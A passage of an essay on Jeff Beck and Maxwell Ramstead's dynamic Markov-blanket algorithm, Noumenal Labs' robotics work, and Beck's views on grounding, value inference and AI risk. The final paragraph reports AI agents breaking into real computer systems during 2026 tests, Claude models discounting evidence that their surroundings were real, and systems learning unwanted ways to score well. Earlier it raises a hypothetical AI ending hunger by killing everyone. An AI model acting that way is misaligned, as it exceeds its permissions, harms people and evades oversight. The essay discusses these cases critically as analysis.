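The definition still admits far too many things. Any particle at any moment has a Markov blanket, consisting of its neighbours just before, during and after that moment. Beck and Ramstead therefore add Occam's razor, a principle from outside the theory, under which the best boundaries are those that give the simplest description of the whole system. A proton, in their example, is made of many smaller particles, but the label "proton" is useful because someone who knows that a thing is a proton can predict its behaviour without tracking what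 goes on inside. They don't claim that the labels have any deeper metaphysical significance, much as Beck is agnostic about whether momentum is real or just convenient.

### Labels that move

The algorithm receives detailed measurements of many small elements, such as the temperature at each point along a fuse. It labels each element at each moment as environment, boundary or interior. It also infers a few large-scale variables that summarise each group's behaviour, and each element's measurements depend only on the variables for its current group. Labels can change over time, but an element must become part of the boundary before it can move between environment and interior.

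To keep the computation manageable, Beck and Ramstead assume that the large-scale variables change according to linear equations, with some coefficients set to zero so that the environment and the interior can't affect each other directly. They also let each label cover several "roles", so burnt and unburnt fuse can both count as environment even though they behave quite differently.

Beck and Ramstead fitted the model by variational Bayesian expectation maximisation, as in the mixture-network paper. The algorithm updates the labels using its current estimate of the large-scale variables, then updates those variables using the new labels, and repeats until both settle. It then revises the equations that connect them and starts again. They ran the algorithm at least ten times on each problem and kept the run with the highest lower bound on the log-probability of the data. This bound, the negative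 of the free energy, implements Occam's razor by penalising unnecessary complexity.

### The fuse, worked through

The burning fuse is the most important test because critics had used flames as a counterexample. It is also a return to Beck's doctoral subject, and the paper cites his 2003 model with Volpert.

Beck and Ramstead first treat the flame mathematically. They define its boundary as the moving point y_b(t) that separates burnt from unburnt fuse, and require the temperature there to equal the ignition temperature θ. Out of all the ways the temperature could evolve, they choose those that depart least from ordinary heat flow while meeting this requirement. The most probable temperature T then satisfies

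∂T/∂t − ∂²T/∂y² + hT = q(t) δ(y − y_b(t)).

The left-hand side describes heat spreading along the fuse and escaping at a rate set by h. The right-hand side is a source of heat of strength q, concentrated at the boundary. For a flame moving at a steady speed v, the solution is a temperature that peaks at the boundary and falls off exponentially ahead of it, and the source must have strength

q = θ√(v² + 4h).

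With θ = 0.5 and v = 1, a fuse that loses no heat needs q = 0.5. If h is 0.75, it needs q = 1, twice as much heat, to keep the flame moving at the same speed. Requiring a certain kind of boundary to exist therefore determines how much energy is needed to sustain it. The mathematics works even though no piece of the fuse belongs to the flame permanently.

This calculation assumes that the boundary is already specified, but in the simulation the algorithm had to find it. Beck and Ramstead gave it data from 200 flames, with the fuel, oxidiser and temperature recorded at 200 places at each of 800 moments. They varied the fuel along the fuse and the oxidiser over time, as if the fuse were burning in a wind, so the flames sped up, slowed down and sometimes went out.

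In the best solution, the algorithm first labels a piece of fuse as environment. It changes the label to boundary when the flame arrives, interior while the piece burns, boundary again at the back of the reaction zone, and environment once the piece has burnt. In one run, the flame dies at about time 120, and the interior and boundary labels disappear at the same time. The algorithm summarises the 600 measurements at each moment with about six large-scale variables.

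Beck and Ramstead were surprised that the interior variable mainly tracked how much heat the flame released, and that the environment variable was the better guide to where the flame was. Researchers in this field often describe the inside of a system as representing the outside. The algorithm also sometimes settled on solutions with the burnt fuse as the object and the hot region as its boundary, but these scored lower, so the selection rule rejected them.

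### Three other tests

Newton's cradle is a row of five hanging balls in which a ball swinging in at one end sends another out at the other. An older method that looks for a fixed blanket picked out an object centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved. The new algorithm usually labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment, with a boundary that appeared only briefly during collisions. Its second most common result labelled the still balls as the boundary, with the object swinging on one side and the environment on the other. Both results match ways that people see the toy, but they also support Bruineberg and colleagues' point, because the same system has two reasonable partitions and the data don't determine which one to use.

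The Lorenz attractor comes from three equations whose solution circles one of two lobes and switches between them unpredictably. The algorithm labeled the moving point "object" near the left lobe, "environment" near the right and "boundary" in between. These labels divide the motion sensibly, but the system is a single point with nothing around it. The algorithm can therefore find a boundary where there is no thing with an inside and an outside, so finding one does not show that an object exists.

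The last test used Particle Lenia, a simulation in which particles attract and repel one another and gather into something like a cell. Beck and Ramstead allowed the algorithm up to 11 objects, and it used five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight one. It separated the nucleus from the membrane without a prior description of either. It also gave the same membrane a new label when its shape changed, so some of its "objects" are stages in the development of a single structure.

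Beck and Ramstead conclude that their demonstrations "show definitively" that the framework can model dynamic objects, and that this settles the debate. The fuse demonstration answers the claim that a flame can't have a Markov blanket. Their reply to Aguilera and colleagues rests more on the mathematics, which describes whole histories and so no longer requires the system to have settled into a steady state. The mathematics still assumes that the inside and outside interact only through a boundary, and the demonstrations don't show how many real systems meet that condition. Beck and Ramstead concede a good deal to Bruineberg and colleagues, agreeing that the free energy principle can't choose among blankets by itself. A modeller still has to decide how many objects to allow for and how many variables to give each one.

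The four tests are also simple. They use simulated data and are judged mainly by whether the labels look right to a person. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that this version can't be relied on for prediction. Its linear equations treat any nonlinear behaviour as noise, and without new data the accuracy of its labels soon falls towards chance. Beck and Ramstead planned to fix both problems with a model that can switch between different sets of equations.

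### Robots on solar farms

Noumenal next moved into robotics, where prediction matters. An undated job advertisement, Noumenal Labs' *Robotics Systems Research Engineer*, describes a platform on which people control robots remotely while the robots learn from them, with a focus on outdoor work. Capital Factory's *Noumenal Labs*, an undated profile for investors, places the company in Dallas and reports that it had raised $1.4 million. Its first commercial partner manages vegetation on solar farms in Texas, and Noumenal was building a robot system to help with labour shortages and costs. This work is much more practical than simulating a fuse, but no published results from it are known.

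Beck still spoke for the project in his interview of 31 December 2025, describing what "we" were building. His latest known public appearance is in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Dr. Jeff Beck* (2026), an interview on agency and energy-based models dated 25 January 2026. His job title in 2026 is unconfirmed.

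## Public statements on AI and alignment

Most of Beck's known public statements on AI come from interviews with Tim Scarfe, the host of Machine Learning Street Talk. The earliest known interview, *The Bayesian Brain*, came out as a podcast on 16 October 2023. Its list of topics includes Bayesian inference, emergence and how to steer emergent systems, but has no heading for alignment. Alignment became prominent in 2025, when Beck and his colleagues at Noumenal Labs began to describe the kind of AI they wanted to build.

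### Words and objects

The company's February 2025 white paper, subtitled *How To Build A Brain*, begins with grounding, or tying a system's representations to a domain that gives them meaning. Beck later told Machine Learning Street Talk that every model has some grounding, if only in its data, so the useful question is which domain to choose. A vision-language model, for instance, ties images to words. He thought developers had chosen words mainly because they wanted models they could talk to.

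Ramstead and colleagues call today's systems "word models" and consider language a poor foundation for a machine meant to understand the world as people do. Most animals get by without language. It also describes the physical world imprecisely, and scientists made progress only by inventing a more exact language, mathematics. Language is also an unreliable record of thought. In psychology experiments, people often explain their choices in ways that sound reasonable but don't fit what they did.

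In the white paper, Ramstead and colleagues propose building AI from simple models of physical objects instead. They argue from the free energy principle that an animal of our size can survive only by modelling the rocks, water and other animals around it. They conclude that models of objects and their interactions are the basic elements of human thought, and that people combine these models to form more sophisticated ideas.

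It doesn't follow from the principle that people think in objects, because many different models could fit the same behaviour. The white paper has better support in developmental psychology, where research suggests that children have good intuitions about physical objects from a very young age.

The engineering argument is also stronger. A system that knows 1,000 types of object would have about 500,000 pairs to learn if it learned separately how each type interacts with every other, and it could not predict what would happen when two types met for the first time. Physicists avoid this problem by describing interactions in the same terms, forces. Someone who knows the mass, shape and motion of two objects can predict a collision that nobody has seen. Ramstead and colleagues want AI to discover a generalised version of forces from data.

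In December 2025 Beck explained how a robot might use such models. In his example, a robot managing a warehouse has small models of boxes, forklifts and workers, but none of a cat. When a cat walks in, the robot's predictions fail and it stops. It sends a picture to a server that has a much larger collection of models, and the server returns seven or eight candidates. The robot watches the cat, keeps the model that predicts it best and sends the others back.

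A robot that could recognise its own ignorance would be safer than one that carried on regardless. But failed predictions show only that the robot's current models fit badly. If it mistook a cat for a small box on wheels, and this model predicted the cat's next few steps well enough, the robot would not stop. Beck acknowledged a month later that stopping every time also has drawbacks. He wanted a robot to poke its first beach ball gently, as a child would. He also wanted to try this in simulation first, in case the most informative experiment was to kick the ball as hard as possible.

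The white paper calls a shared form of representation "a prerequisite for authentic alignment" between people and machines. Sharing one can't be sufficient for alignment, since people presumably represent the world in the same form and still want different things. It may not be necessary either, because people can often judge a machine by its results without knowing how it represents the problem. A shared form of representation would be most useful for finding out what a machine believes, which Beck's later argument about rewards requires.

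### Something new

Other researchers share Beck's doubts about language. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026), who also builds Bayesian models of thought, cites brain-imaging studies that distinguish the brain's language system from the systems it uses for other kinds of thinking. He concludes that language alone is not enough to build thinking machines. These studies are good evidence about people, but a machine might acquire the same abilities in another way.

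In a 2025 interview, Beck said he would not call a language model intelligent until it produced something new rather than a recombination of its training data. In December he predicted that a system without an object-centred understanding of the world would only adapt old solutions to new purposes.

AI systems have since solved several famous open problems in mathematics. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026) describes a paper that Anthropic posted on 2 December 2026, signed by its model Claude. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator (a kind of well-behaved transformation) on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace.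 An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

On any ordinary reading, this passes Beck's test, because the model had no known counterexample to copy. Even if the proof combines existing techniques, that shouldn't disqualify it, because Beck's own example of human invention is the airplane, in which an engineer combines a wing for lift with a jet engine for thrust.

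The proof shows that a machine can do important original work in at least one field without being built from models of everyday objects. It is less relevant to physical grounding. Constructing an operator doesn't require a model of forklifts, so the result doesn't show that a system trained mainly on text could cope with a cat in a warehouse.

Beck had half expected his test to be overtaken. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *VAEs Are Energy-Based Models?* (January 2026), Scarfe asked him whether there would always be some benchmark task that machines couldn't do. Beck thought so, because whenever an algorithm meets one challenge, somebody proposes another. He considered it critical that a system be able to build new models for new situations, but said he would never name one feature that would make a system truly intelligent. This position was more cautious than the one he took in 2025.

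### Why actions don't reveal values

A reward function scores outcomes to define what an agent is trying to achieve. In chess or Go the reward function is obvious because a player either wins or loses, but elsewhere somebody has to make up the numbers. Beck's example is a self-driving car that loses 10 points for running over a squirrel and 50 for a cat. With those scores, the car should hit four squirrels to spare one cat, but hit the cat to spare six squirrels, though whoever picked the numbers may never have thought about either case.

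It would be better to learn the numbers from people, but Beck sees this as difficult because people act on their beliefs and values together. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that the two are "fundamentally conflated" when an observer sees only actions.

For example, suppose two people each decide whether to take an umbrella:

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of rain | 20% | 50% |
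| Cost of getting wet | 10 | 4 |
| Expected loss without an umbrella | 2 | 2 |
| Expected loss if both believe 30% | 3 | 1.2 |

Each person takes the umbrella if the expected loss exceeds the nuisance of carrying it, so both take it if the nuisance is 1 and leave it if the nuisance is 3. An observer could not tell these two people apart however often the umbrella's weight was varied, because their choices depend only on the product of belief and loss.

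The last row shows how to separate them. If both come to trust the same forecast of a 30% chance of rain, and the nuisance is 2, the first person takes the umbrella and the second doesn't. Beck thinks people resolve disagreements in much this way, by asking each other for reasons and sharing facts the other has missed until each understands how the other forms beliefs. Any remaining disagreement must be about values. He wants artificial agents to learn human values by a similar process, so it matters whether people and machines can compare their beliefs.

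This solution fits poorly with his complaint about language. If people's explanations of their own behaviour are among the least reliable data in psychology, an AI can't learn their reasons just by asking. Beck could reply that a person may report the chance of rain accurately and still be wrong about why she took her umbrella. An AI would then have to check people's reported beliefs against their other choices.

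One such choice is a bet. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains should be worth 20 cents to the first person and 50 cents to the second. But this requires an assumption about their values, namely that a dollar is worth as much to them whether or not it rains. So Beck is right that behaviour alone can't separate the two, though adding a modest assumption sometimes can.

Researchers have used such assumptions in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. Most methods assume that the observer knows how the environment works. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead estimates the agent's rewards and its beliefs about the environment together, using a prior on how accurate those beliefs are. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) considers the harder problem of inferring an agent's whole mental state from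 only its policy, the rule that determines its actions, and suggests that the computation would probably be infeasible in practice.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann reached a more pessimistic result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into actions. Someone who carries an umbrella may want to stay dry and plan well, may want to get wet but plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what would get her wet, or may want nothing and carry the umbrella out of habit. All three accounts predict the same behaviour, and the strange ones need not be more complicated than the sensible one, so a preference for simple explanations doesn't identify the right one.

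Beck's argument concerns people who hold different beliefs but otherwise choose sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption that people choose sensibly, so even a long conversation about beliefs might not reveal someone's values. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a practical approach, which is to watch people do tasks where the observer already knows the reward. In a driving task, for instance, researchers can assume that drivers don't want to hit obstacles and use their collisions to estimate their skill. This works only to the extent that people behave similarly in tasks where the reward is unknown.

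### Agency as a matter of degree

Before inferring an agent's goals, an observer has to decide what counts as an agent. In his January 2026 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, Beck pointed out that if an agent is anything that carries out a policy, then a rock is an agent. People usually mean something that does more, such as plan or work out what would happen if it acted differently. Beck considers this kind of reasoning the defining feature of an agent.

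Planning happens inside a system, so behaviour alone may not reveal it. A chess program that searches through future positions could make exactly the same moves as an enormous table that lists a move for every position. Beck therefore asks which model explains the behaviour most simply. If a plain input-output function needs a huge number of parameters and a model that plans ahead needs only 40, he uses the planning model and calls the system an agent. He thinks agency comes in degrees, depending on how sophisticated the internal states must be. He suggested measuring it with something like transfer entropy, which captures how much one thing's past helps predict another's future.

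This is a sensible way to choose a model, and Beck admits that it can't prove what is going on inside. Armstrong and Mindermann's result adds another limit, since simplicity might indicate that a system plans, but not what it is planning for.

Beck dislikes sharp distinctions, but he makes one about agents, which he believes must be physical. In his view, an exact simulation of him would be an agent if someone put it in his body, but a computer model that predicted an agent's every action would not. It is unclear how this applies to software that sends emails and makes purchases, since it has no body but does act on the world.

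### Changing goals in small steps

Beck thinks it is dangerous to specify an AI's goals carelessly. At the end of the January interview he proposed a safer method, based on maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an extreme case, in which every action earns the same reward and any behaviour at all is therefore optimal. The maximum entropy method considers all the patterns of behaviour that match the observed averages and chooses the one that assumes the least beyond them. In the simplest case, with a single choice among outcomes x, the probability of each outcome depends on its reward R(x) as

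p(x) ∝ exp(R(x)), so R(x) = ln p(x) + constant.

If 90 of every 100 people have enough to eat and 10 go hungry, the inferred reward for being fed exceeds the reward for going hungry by ln(90/10) = 2.20. An AI with this reward function would try to reproduce the present situation. Beck would then change the target slightly, perhaps to 91 and 9, which raises the difference to 2.31, and check the consequences before changing it again. He compares the method to active inference, where an agent's goals also take the form of probable outcomes.

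He contrasts this with an AI that is told to end world hunger and does so by killing everyone. The formula helps explain what is wrong with that instruction, because a target of 100 fed and none hungry makes the difference in reward infinite, so avoiding hunger would outweigh everything else.

The proposal is attractive because it starts from a world people already live in, and early mistakes should be small. However, it treats whatever happens as what people want. Ten people in a hundred may go hungry because of a war or a failed harvest, though nobody wanted that. Beck's argument about beliefs also applies here. He recalled a time when people thought alcoholism caused lung cancer, because alcoholics smoked more. If people had given up drinking to protect their lungs but kept smoking, an AI that assumed they knew the facts would have concluded that they didn't much mind lung cancer.

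Changing the target is also riskier than reproducing the present. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2004 result that matching an expert's averages is enough to imitate the expert, but does not identify a unique reward function. Two reward functions can therefore imply the same behaviour today but different actions once circumstances change. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) offers a partial remedy. It shows that some quantities can be estimated without knowing which reward function is correct, because they are the same under every reward function that fits the data. An AI could make only the changes that are improvements under all of these reward functions, though there might be few of them.

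A small change in the target also doesn't guarantee a harmless action. If one of the ten hungry people dies, 9 of the remaining 99 are hungry, or 9.1%, which is very close to the new target of 9%. A designer could add deaths to the list of outcomes, but safety would then depend on the list being complete, as it does with hand-written rewards. Beck's version also records how people currently act, which should discourage an AI from using methods that people don't. This protection is limited because the AI has to do something differently to change the outcome.

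Small steps limit the damage from a bad choice, but somebody must still choose the direction of each change and decide whether the result is an improvement. Beck had said in December that, "barring divine intervention", there is no objectively correct way to choose a reward function.

### People as the main risk

Beck prefaced his remarks on AI risk by saying they were well outside his area of expertise. He worried more about malicious people than malicious AI, and gave the example of someone writing a computer virus that takes down the internet. He didn't expect AI to go rogue, partly because it was "not that advanced" and partly because people would keep setting its goals for a very long time. He also expected developers to release new systems in restricted settings at first and watch them closely.

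Beck also worried that people would let machines think for them and become "reward function selectors", who only approve or reject what an AI has done. In December he accepted that people could avoid this by using AI only to predict the consequences of actions and making the decisions themselves, but he thought they really wanted agents that could act on their behalf. He calls himself a techno-optimist and compares AI to the tractor, which freed most people from farm work to do things they found more interesting. He expects human curiosity to prevent the worst outcome, and acknowledges that this is a belief about people more than about AI.

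Beck's reassurance about rogue AI depends on the claim that algorithms "simply do what they are told". During tests in 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into real computer systems, and Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its Claude models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Beck could fairly answer that people had set the tasks and built the faulty tests. But developers choose only the training objective, and a system can learn to pursue a task in ways that scored well in training but that nobody wanted. So besides choosing goals carefully, developers need to check what the trained system is pursuing, and by Beck's own argument they can't do that from its behaviour alone.
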